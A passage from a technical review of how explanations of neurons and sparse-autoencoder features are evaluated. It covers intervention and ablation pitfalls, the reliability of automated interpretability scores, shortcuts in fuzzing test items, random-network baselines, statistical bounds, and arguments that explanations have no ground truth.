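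The method's change moved the target feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time for features of individual image patches, and 87.0% of the time for features of the vector that summarises a whole image. If the feature hasn't gone up, a change in the picture is weak evidence of the effect of increasing the feature.

### Does intervention settle the question?

An intervention shows what the network does in a state the researcher has created, which the network may never enter by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose natural activations always lie within a circle of radius r around some centre. One input puts them at (r, 0) relative to the centre and another at (0, r). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first run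 into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each activation is normal by itself. With enough such copies, the same thing happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

An unnatural state often does no harm. The years neuron described at the start could take any activation, natural or not, without affecting anything downstream. But Grant and colleagues also construct examples in which the unnatural state activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. The output can then change exactly as the explanation predicts, but for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works.

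Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. They then searched for activation directions whose replacement would change "he" to "she" or the reverse. With pathways that pushed neurons into unusual states, 81–100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways.

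In unmodified models, the problem looks much rarer. At most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons being outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the model's normal direction. Their check works less well for unnatural combinations in which each neuron stays within its range, as in the circle example. Copying one neuron's activation from a real run is probably safer than an open-ended search or a very strong push, but no one has a list of the interventions that work for the right reason in an ordinary model.

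Ablation can also miss real effects. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads in several models, though it was incomplete and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that other components oppose the removed one even before the ablation, and that removing it ends this opposition. For example, one component may add 5 to a token's score while a later one responds by subtracting 3. Deleting the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. This is the correct net effect, but it understates what the component itself contributes.

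Several units can also carry the same information, so ablating one may have little effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a model can adopt, ablating one SAE feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers already knew to be tied to it. Ablating groups of features has clearer effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating selected sets of features lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of similarly active features, in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one case, accuracy was 95.7% without five selected features and 98.3% without five random ones. This supports a causal claim about the five features as a group, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

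A failed ablation is weak evidence against a causal claim, because other features may carry the same signal. *Many Are My Names* therefore uses steering, which adds a signal and so works even if other features carry it too. Successful steering is still incomplete evidence for a causal claim, because it shows only that a feature can produce an effect at a chosen strength. The same feature may do almost nothing at the activations it has in ordinary text.

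Most explanations don't supply a prediction that an experiment could test. The explanation "numbers", for example, doesn't specify whether changing the neuron should affect a conversion from miles, a comparison of two dates or the chance that the next word is a number. Huang and colleagues note that two neurons might both have the explanation "numerical values" even though one in the first layer detects a number and one in a middle layer compares two. They had to choose the test tasks themselves. They argue that success on one task would be strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure only reduces confidence in it, because a suitable task might still exist.

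The direction of the effect is just as unclear. The OPT-66B neuron that fires on "title" has output weights that point away from that word. If its effect matches those weights, the explanation "title" would fail a steering test that checks for more titles, but it could pass one that checks for any change involving the word. Someone also has to judge whether the resulting text is about the concept, and here too people disagree about what fits a phrase.

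An explanation could avoid much of this by stating an experimental result: "setting this neuron to zero at a year makes the correct answer less likely in prompts of the form 'The year after … is'". Researchers could check that sentence directly and report the size of the effect. But the sentence is much longer than "years", and it makes no claim about prompts of any other form.

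## Whether scores are repeatable and depend on the explanation

A simulation score of 0.7 supports an explanation only if rerunning the test would give about the same score and a wrong explanation would have scored lower. A test can give repeatable scores even when a wrong explanation would score just as high.

### Scoring the same features again

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues scored the same SAE features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They aimed for about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used four corpora, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and four wordings of each explanation (the original and three paraphrases). They also randomly drew five sets of ten example texts from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The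 four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (a FADE measure).

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in a score that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance of the features' typical scores, and σ²(within) is the variance of a single feature's score from run to run. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when there are no stable differences between features. The table gives the ICC for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

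| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affected its simulation score, but no differences between features stayed stable when new texts were drawn. One Pythia feature was explained in all five draws as "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" or something very close, yet its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the differences to the texts they used for scoring. Their published prompt also calls for one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues had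 the scorer predict one per token, so each correlation probably rests on few numbers. That would make it noisier than the original simulation score.

Luck in the choice of texts can't fully explain the variation between draws, though. The average simulation score over all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. Independent luck would nearly cancel out across about 240 features, moving the average by only about 0.02. The averages for Apertus ranged from −0.13 to 0.46, and the same draws gave the highest and lowest averages in both models. Something common to every feature in a draw, perhaps a shared random seed, probably moved the scores together. The ICC counts such a shift as unreliability, even though it may have a simple, removable cause.

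The order of the features wasn't stable either, so the scores didn't just shift equally for all features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of runs, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. For simulation on Pythia, this overlap between draws was 0.82 times what random lists would give. Two random lists of ten from 240 features share 0.4 features on average, and the real lists shared slightly fewer. Someone who picked the ten best-explained features for closer study would therefore pick an almost entirely different ten after a new draw. Across paraphrases, about seven of the ten stayed the same.

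The ICC can be low even when a score is stable. Detection gave the algebra feature exactly 0.65 in all five draws, yet detection's ICC across draws was only 0.18 for Pythia, because almost every feature scored close to 0.6 and there was little difference between them. The low ICCs for fuzzing may have a similar cause. Average fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so these results are weak evidence about fuzzing in setups where it works better.

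Averaging over several draws helps if the score contains some stable signal. For k independent draws, the ICC of the average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

For detection on Pythia, a single draw has an ICC of 0.18, and raising it to 0.75 would require averaging 14 draws. If the ICC of a single draw is zero, no number of draws is enough.

### Corpora and autoencoder designs

The low ICCs for corpora are harder to interpret because, as Van der Ben and colleagues point out, an explanation can be accurate for one kind of text and not for another. They had the explainer write a new explanation for each corpus. One feature's explanation was about products and services on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, but about disclosures and directives on Wikipedia. Its simulation score fell from 0.81 on the Pile to 0.44 on Wikipedia, perhaps because the feature itself behaves differently there. Another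 feature's explanation was about bacteria on the Pile and computer viruses on program code. Its scores stayed fairly high across corpora, which suggests that the feature responds to infection in a broad sense.

Specialisation is a less convincing explanation for differences between similar corpora. The Pile and C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, both consist largely of general text, yet their top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more than random lists would. Some of the variation across corpora is therefore probably sampling noise, though the study can't show how much.

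Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much the draw, the corpus and the design each contributed to the variation in simulation scores. For Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. For Apertus, the shares were 47%, 39% and 3%. The design's largest share was 15%, for detection scores on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

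These percentages describe individual scores. Comparisons of designs use averages over many features, which cancel most of the independent noise but not the shift between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation scores of three designs ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, a much narrower range than five draws produced for a single design. The Matryoshka design scored lowest of the three on Pythia and highest on Apertus. Researchers may avoid much of this problem by scoring all designs on the same draw, but a reader comparing figures from two papers can't.

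The study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so other setups may be more stable or less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating every evaluation over several draws. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap of less than twice the chance level, as a warning. Tests that score a whole SAE have similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs, partly by rerunning its tests on an unchanged SAE with new random seeds. Two of the tests did so badly that Chanin advises against using them, and even the most reliable one did not separate variants of the same design well.

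### A high score from counting marks

Repeating a run can't reveal a flaw that every run shares. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such flaws in how researchers build test items. The largest part of the study covered 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model judges the marks in 25 short passages, 20 that activate the feature and five that don't.

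The program that builds the passages marks tokens differently in activating and non-activating passages. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that passage. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the program marks some at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation per activating passage, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 0.3 threshold, so non-activating passages get more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

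This makes it possible to do the task without the explanation. Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a passage has the number of marks that the program puts on non-activating passages in that run, and "yes" otherwise. In one run, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right.

Chen measured success by balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

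Always answering "yes" scores 0.5, although it is right on 20 of 25 passages. The counting rule scored 0.969, and the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

The rule has an advantage because it is given the number of marks to look for. A version without this information answers "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It reached 0.902 on 500 further GPT-2 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, Chen couldn't establish whether this version beat the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs Chen checked, which is good evidence that it is right.

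Other test sets contain different clues. The stored GPT-2 passages have 17 tokens each, and in 91% of those that activate the feature, the strongest activation is on the ninth token. A simulator that always predicted activation on the ninth token alone would get an average correlation of 0.73. A newer version of the fuzzing program doesn't centre passages on the strongest activation, but it marks the token at the same position in every non-activating passage. It marks that position in only 4% of activating passages, so a rule that checks whether it is marked scores 0.978.

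The data from OpenAI's original project provide weaker evidence. Each neuron's file lists the five passages with the strongest activations first. For 400 neurons, predicting activation throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from the explanations averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the file, so it couldn't have used this rule. But a simulator that recognised the right passages could beat GPT-4's score without knowing which tokens in them activate the neuron.

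### Did the language models use the clues?

The success of a simple rule doesn't prove that a language model followed it. In 613 activating passages, the number of marks matched that of the non-activating ones. If the language models had been counting marks, they would have rejected these passages more often, but neither did. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token had no mark, as a model relying on position would. Passages without a central mark may also be harder to judge, although Llama 3.1 70B accepted them only 4 points less often.

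Chen then removed the clues by giving non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama's balanced accuracy changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not depended on the number or position of the marks.

It could still have done part of the task without the explanation, because the text contains clues too. Marks scattered over "of", "the" and a comma look wrong under almost any explanation. In a related test, Chen trained a small model to predict activations in the stored passages without explanations. It scored 83% as high as the same model trained with explanations. So removing the clues in the marks isn't enough to show that a score depends on the explanation.

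Chen's proposed standard deals with both kinds of clue. Let s(e) be the score with the real explanation e, s(e′) the score with an explanation e′ that belongs to a different feature, and g the best score of any rule that uses only the way the items were built. The score counts as evidence about e only if

s(e) > g and s(e′) ≤ g

The first condition rules out success that comes from how the items were constructed. The second deals with clues in the text, which would help the scorer just as much when the explanation is wrong.

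To test whether a scorer could meet this standard, Chen built new passages of 64 tokens, cut from web text at random points so that a token's position would not help predict its activation. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its simulated activations had an average correlation with the real ones of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Rules based on position scored about zero. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, scoring 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

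These results are good evidence that a simulation score can depend heavily on the explanation. Jev scored higher on the stored passages, averaging 0.478. But always predicting the central token scores over 0.7 on those passages, so by Chen's standard Jev's higher score is not evidence about the explanations. The new passages were also longer, and further tests suggested that most of the difference in Jev's scores came from length, not centring.

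Published rankings of features or SAEs could still be right, because giving every feature the same undeserved boost would not change their order. Chen ranked the 49 features by Jev's scores on the stored passages. This ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with Jev's ranking on the new passages and 0.51 with a ranking by how well the central-token rule did. These correlations did not meet the criterion, fixed in advance, for concluding that the clue had distorted the ranking. But the test would probably have missed a moderate distortion. When Chen planted a central clue for about half the features, the test detected the problem in none of 200 trials.

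Chen also checked one published comparison between two SAEs, in which the larger had scored 0.03 higher. With Llama as the scorer, removing the clues in the marks changed this gap by only 0.004. This is reassuring for that pair, but other pairs need their own checks.

### Random networks and random directions

A score can depend on the explanation and still not show that a feature matters to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

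They also tested a control in which a word got a new random list of numbers as its input each time it appeared. Scores were close to chance, which shows that the test doesn't always give high scores. But in an ordinary random network, "violin" gets the same list every time, and random weights preserve much of the difference between that list and the lists for other words. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that fires on "violin". The explanation "the word 'violin'" is then true, and a good test should give it a high score.

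The features of trained and random models did differ in a way that the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those features respond to something more abstract than a single word. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A list of explanations might make this difference obvious to a reader.

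Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found learned computation in a trained model. Their paper also cites results in which trained and random models differ. An earlier study of single-layer transformers found that these scores clearly separated trained from random models, and in the smaller Pythia models, random versions scored relatively low. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Useful chess concepts, such as a fork, need not line up with single input tokens, so SAEs may recover fewer of them from a random network.

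Some of the similarity may come from the method of explaining and scoring. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, accepted the results but attributed them partly to this method. Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that a score based on explanations depends on the quality of the explainer and scorer as well as on how interpretable the feature is. If a weak explainer tends to name a single word for every feature, it may do well on a random network but miss what distinguishes a trained one.

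Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | each feature's decoder direction | when each feature fires |
| Frozen encoder | the weights that determine when each feature fires | the threshold for firing and the decoder direction |
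| Soft-frozen decoder | the rough direction, within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a random start | when each feature fires, and some of the direction |

The baselines scored 0.87 on an automatic test of explanations, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. Scores were also close on a test of whether individual features track known concepts (0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the SAEs) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

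The baselines are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the SAE still learns when each feature should fire, which is the behaviour that an input claim describes. A soft-frozen direction can lie up to 37 degrees from its random start, and at that angle 36% of its squared length comes from a component that training was free to choose. The frozen encoder is the strictest test of input claims, since training can adjust only the threshold. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the explanation test only once per SAE, and van der Ben and colleagues' results suggest caution about a gap as small as 0.03 from a single run.

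Even so, both studies undermine the common inference that a high score means the model learned the feature or uses it. The score is poor evidence for this, because features that nobody would expect the model to have learned or to use score almost as well. It can still be good evidence that an explanation describes the inputs on which a feature fires. Researchers who want to claim more than that should first run a random baseline.

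### How much a sample can guarantee

Given how much scores vary between samples, researchers may want a guarantee instead of a single number. Yan and colleagues provide one for methods that choose the best explanation from a fixed list of K candidates. Their proof starts with one candidate. For the share of inputs on which a unit and a concept agree, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the measured value on n random inputs misses the true one by more than ε:

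chance of a larger error ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of the K candidates has an error this large is at most K times the chance for a single candidate. Setting that product equal to the accepted risk δ and solving for ε gives their bound, √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n), which is 0.023 for K = 1,000 candidates, n = 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

The number of candidates has little effect on the bound because it appears inside a logarithm. A million candidates would raise the bound only to 0.030. The method picks the candidate with the highest measured agreement. In the worst case, the sample overstates the chosen candidate's agreement by ε and understates the best candidate's by ε, so the chosen candidate's true agreement is at most 2ε, or 0.046, below the best candidate's.

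IoU has a bound of the same form, but only inputs that fit the concept or make the unit fire count towards n. If there are 20 of these among the 10,000, then

ε = √(ln(2,000/0.05) / 40) = 0.51

IoU runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.51 is about half the scale. The guarantee for the chosen candidate doubles that error to 1.03, which is more than the whole scale, so it rules out no possible score. To reduce ε to 0.1, researchers would need about 530 inputs that count, or 265,000 inputs in total if the same proportion counted.

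The small bound for accuracy is no more useful for a unit that rarely fires. If the unit fires on 20 of 10,000 inputs, an explanation that matches none of the inputs has an accuracy of 0.998, which meets the guarantee of being within 0.046 of the best.

The bound also assumes a finite list of candidates, but a language model can write almost any sentence. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the finished explanation on new inputs. K is then 1, however many candidates the explainer considered, because only one explanation is being tested.

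### A set of candidates instead of one

Yan and colleagues also offer a way to report uncertainty about which explanation is best, using a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap. They draw n inputs at random with replacement from a probing dataset of n inputs, so some appear several times and others not at all. They run the explanation method on this new dataset, record the concept it chooses, and repeat the process 100 times. Starting with the most frequent concept, they then add concepts to a set until it covers at least 95 runs. For example, if the method chose "violin" 60 times, "cello" 25 times, "guitar" 11 times and "banjo" 4 times, the set would be "violin", "cello" and "guitar", which together cover 96 runs.

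They applied this to two methods for image models. Network Dissection compares the parts of an image where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled. CLIP-Dissect uses a model that matches images with words. The table gives the average share of runs that produced the most frequent concept and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Image model | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
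|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79%, 2.1 concepts | 67%, 3.1 concepts |
| ViT-B/16 | 91%, 1.3 concepts | 51%, 5.9 concepts |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28%, 7.0 concepts | 54%, 5.6 concepts |

Which method is more stable depends on the model. For ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection would usually have given a different explanation with another sample, which a single explanation would not reveal. Repeating the analysis with new samples would reveal it, and this can add little running time. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added only about 30%, because the activations had to be computed just once. With a language model as explainer, each repetition would require a new explanation.

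Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that the set contains the right concept. If the right concept were missing from a set that covers 95 of 100 runs, all 95 of those runs must have chosen wrongly. That is very unlikely if each run has only a small chance p of error. To show that p is small, they assume that the right concept is on the list of candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by at least a margin Δ. A run can then go wrong only if some measured score is off by Δ/2 or more. For accuracy, this gives

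p ≤ 2K × e^(−nΔ²/2)

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs, a margin of 0.05 keeps p below 1%. With a margin of 0.03, the formula gives a value above 1, so there is no guarantee. For the unit that fires on 20 inputs, a perfect explanation scores only 0.002 higher in accuracy than one that fits nothing, which is far too small a margin for the theorem to apply. With IoU and 20 inputs that count, p could be as high as 9% even at the largest possible margin, 1.

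The calculation also treats the 100 runs as separate chances to get the answer right, but they all reuse the same original inputs. If all the pneumonia X-rays in the dataset carried one hospital's markings, all 100 runs could produce "lung opacity" even if the neuron was responding to the markings.

The two assumptions about the right concept are just as hard to meet. If the list contains "violin" and "guitar" but not "string instruments", the set for a string-instrument neuron can be small, stable and wrong. If a neuron fires equally often on violins and bow ties, "violin" and "bow tie" may have the same score. The margin is then zero and the theorem doesn't apply, although the set may helpfully include both. Researchers can't tell from the data whether the assumptions hold for a particular neuron, because they would already need to know the right explanation to check.

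## Why there is no ground truth to compare an explanation with

In much of machine learning, researchers can check a program's answers against known correct ones, called the ground truth. For a program that recognises dogs, the ground truth is the labels that people have given the pictures. Nobody has such a label for a neuron that ordinary training has produced, so researchers can't check an explanation of it this way. The obvious sources can't supply such a label, for the reasons below.

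1. A ground truth would be an authoritative description of the unit that doesn't depend on the method under test.
2. Training supplies labels for a network's outputs but not for its hidden units.
3. The weights and activations determine exactly what the unit computes, but not which sentence sums it up.
4. Several incompatible sentences can fit any finite record of the unit about equally well.
5. The judgement of people or language models can't be the authority, because it rests on the same samples as the explanation.

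If the premises are right, there is no known correct answer to compare an explanation of an ordinary neuron with. Some explanations may still be true, and there may still be a fact for them to be right about, just as the number of fish in a lake is a fact even if nobody has counted them. The argument doesn't apply to neurons that people have built or trained to do a known job.

Premise 1 is a definition, but it excludes some things that look like answer keys. An older explainer's sentences don't qualify, because nobody has established that they are right. Yan and colleagues' coverage guarantee refers to a right concept, which they compare to the ground truth in ordinary machine learning. That concept doesn't qualify either, because their proof assumes that it exists.

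Premise 2 follows from how training works. Training specifies a meaning only for the output neurons, such as the one whose activation is an image classifier's score for "python". In any earlier layer, two neurons can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing the network's output. The swap also leaves the training error unchanged, so the error can't determine which neuron should have which role.

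Premise 5 holds even though people's labels settle whether a picture shows a dog. Those labels settle it because the question is what people would call the picture. People can likewise settle whether a banjo is a string instrument. But to find out what makes a neuron fire, a person has to study excerpts and activations, just as the explainer did. Fresh excerpts would give the person better evidence, but the person's opinion would still need checking.

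Even careful human labels are too coarse to serve as ground truth. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* found only 235 distinct labels for the 722 features in the hand-labelled collection that has 101 features called "plural nouns", and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. If explanations were scored against these labels, an explainer could get a lower score for describing a feature more exactly than its label does.

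### One small network with 45,543 explanations

Premise 4 is the most contested. The best evidence for it comes from Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025). *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether the usual standards of interpretability research single out one explanation of what a network does. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle narrow it to one value, and the paper applies the term to explanations. The researchers used networks small enough to search every possibility.

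One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR perfectly without the rest. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 different combinations of gates were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

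It may seem strange that one neuron could pass for two different gates. Take an invented neuron that simply adds up its two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | Above 0.5? | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 1 | 2 | yes | yes |

The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. The table covers every possible input, so more data wouldn't settle which gate it is. The rest of the network might help, because Méloux and colleagues dropped an interpretation when it left them unable to describe some later neuron as a gate. Even so, hundreds of combinations of interpretations per circuit passed this test. Some of the ambiguity arises because the researchers allowed only gates as explanations. For the invented neuron, "the number of inputs that are 1" would be a better explanation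 than either gate.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two step-by-step procedures for computing XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out each step. They tested whether interchange interventions on those neurons had the effects that the procedure predicted. For both procedures, they found placements of the steps that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

In further networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other method. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209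 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which neurons carry out the same procedure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Neurons A and B both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Each neuron alone can reproduce the network's behaviour, so "A does it" and "B does it" fit equally well. The neurons are interchangeable, so the two explanations are also equally simple, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer one.

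An intervention can distinguish between these explanations. With X at 1, setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the output doesn't depend on A alone, and the same test on B shows that it doesn't depend on B alone either. Only an explanation that includes both neurons predicts every result. Interventions might also break some of the ties in the XOR network, although the 159 placements had already passed one kind of intervention test.

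### Reasonable settings with contradictory results

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can check whether different ways of searching lead to the same one. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the standard task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices in combination that an analyst has to make, such as how to remove components and how to measure success, and took every option from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and which layers mattered most.

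Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations drawn at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41%) was that the behaviour comes mainly from early layers, and the second most common (28%) was that it comes mainly from late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the claims differed 27.1% of the time. Claims from random circuits of equal size differed more often, so the searches did more than pick circuits at random.

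The study supports premise 4 less directly than the XOR network does, because the circuits didn't fit equally well. Their accuracy on the task ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on their size, and two circuits agreed barely more than chance on which sentences they got right. Mahale therefore shows that competent analysts can reach contradictory conclusions with defensible settings, but some of those conclusions may be worse than others. The study also covers only one model and one task.

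### From circuits to single neurons

If several circuits could do the network's job, one analyst's circuit may include a given neuron and another's may not. This matters for a claim such as "the model uses this neuron to pick the right name", but not for a claim about which inputs activate the neuron, because someone who explains a single neuron has already chosen where to look. The results about logic gates apply more directly to single-neuron explanations, because each gate is an interpretation of one neuron.

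When two ordinary English explanations fit a neuron's record equally well, more data would often decide between them. If the record contains violins, cellos and guitars but no clarinets, "string instruments" and "wooden instruments" may fit equally well, and testing the neuron on a few sentences about clarinets would break the tie. Many of the unstable concepts that Yan and colleagues found by resampling are probably ties of this sort, and a larger sample would settle some of them.

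Other ties between explanations don't depend on sample size. One explanation may miss some of the inputs on which a neuron fires, while another covers them all but also includes inputs on which it doesn't fire. With more text, researchers could measure both kinds of error more precisely, but they would still have to decide how much each kind matters.

A third situation arises when two sentences agree about every activation but disagree about what the neuron is doing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the general problem. Let o be everything that researchers observe and z something that they don't, such as a hidden mechanism. A hypothesis about how the two are related, q(z | o), gives the joint distribution

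p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Summing over z gives p(o) for any q, so we couldn't tell which hypothesis is right even if we knew p(o) perfectly. Suppose a neuron fires on "sorry", which makes up one token in 5,000. One hypothesis is that the neuron registers an apology, and another is that it registers bad news to come. If both hypotheses include the claim that this happens whenever the word appears, they predict exactly the same activations.

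More observations of the same kind can't solve this problem, but an intervention might, because it produces observations of a new kind. Input claims don't have this problem, since they concern only what researchers can observe. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for claims about a neuron's role. It also holds for input claims given any limited sample, but a suitable new text can often distinguish between explanations that fit the sample equally well.

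### The network as its own answer key

An obvious objection to premise 3 is that researchers already have the ground truth. Anyone can download every weight of GPT-2 XL, and the formula for a neuron is exact, complete and independent of any explainer, so it seems to meet the requirement in premise 1. On this view, researchers lack only the skill to read it.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that a full trace of a network's calculation on an input always exists and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. The paper nevertheless calls such traces poor explanations, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. A trace also can't confirm a neuron explanation on its own. It can refute "string instruments", for example by showing that the neuron doesn't fire on "banjo". But no step of the calculation refers to instruments,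 so before the trace can confirm the explanation, someone has to decide which inputs the phrase covers and how many exceptions it allows. Similarly, a complete record of a city's temperatures can't confirm that "the winters are mild" until someone decides what counts as mild.

A more careful version of the reply uses the activations instead of the weights and treats truth as degree of fit. Yan and colleagues describe neuron explanation as machine learning in reverse, because it starts with a fixed neuron and searches for a concept that matches it, rather than starting with a concept and searching for a network. The activations take the place of the labels, and unlike human labels they contain no mistakes. Any concept with a precise definition then has a true degree of fit over the whole distribution of inputs, which can be estimated as closely as desired with a large enough sample.

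This seems right for input claims, but only once researchers have chosen a measure of fit, and the activations don't determine that choice. Even measures that pass the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues can rank the same two explanations differently. Researchers must also decide how well an explanation has to fit to count as true. Few people would call an explanation with a correlation of 0.2 true just because it scored higher than 999 others.

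### The shortest adequate explanation

Scientists in other fields also find that several theories fit the same data, and they don't conclude that there is no right answer. They prefer theories that are simple, cover many phenomena and make successful new predictions. In *Evaluating Explanations*, the sequel to *A Mathematical Philosophy*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this idea to neural networks. They collect such "explanatory virtues" from several schools of philosophy of science and argue that these virtues are signs of truth as well as being convenient.

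They also set conditions that an explanation must meet before its virtues count. It must concern the model itself, refer to real things inside it, make testable predictions and trace a continuous chain of causes. The explanation "string instruments" is testable but describes no chain of causes, so by this standard a typical neuron explanation is at most part of a mechanistic explanation.

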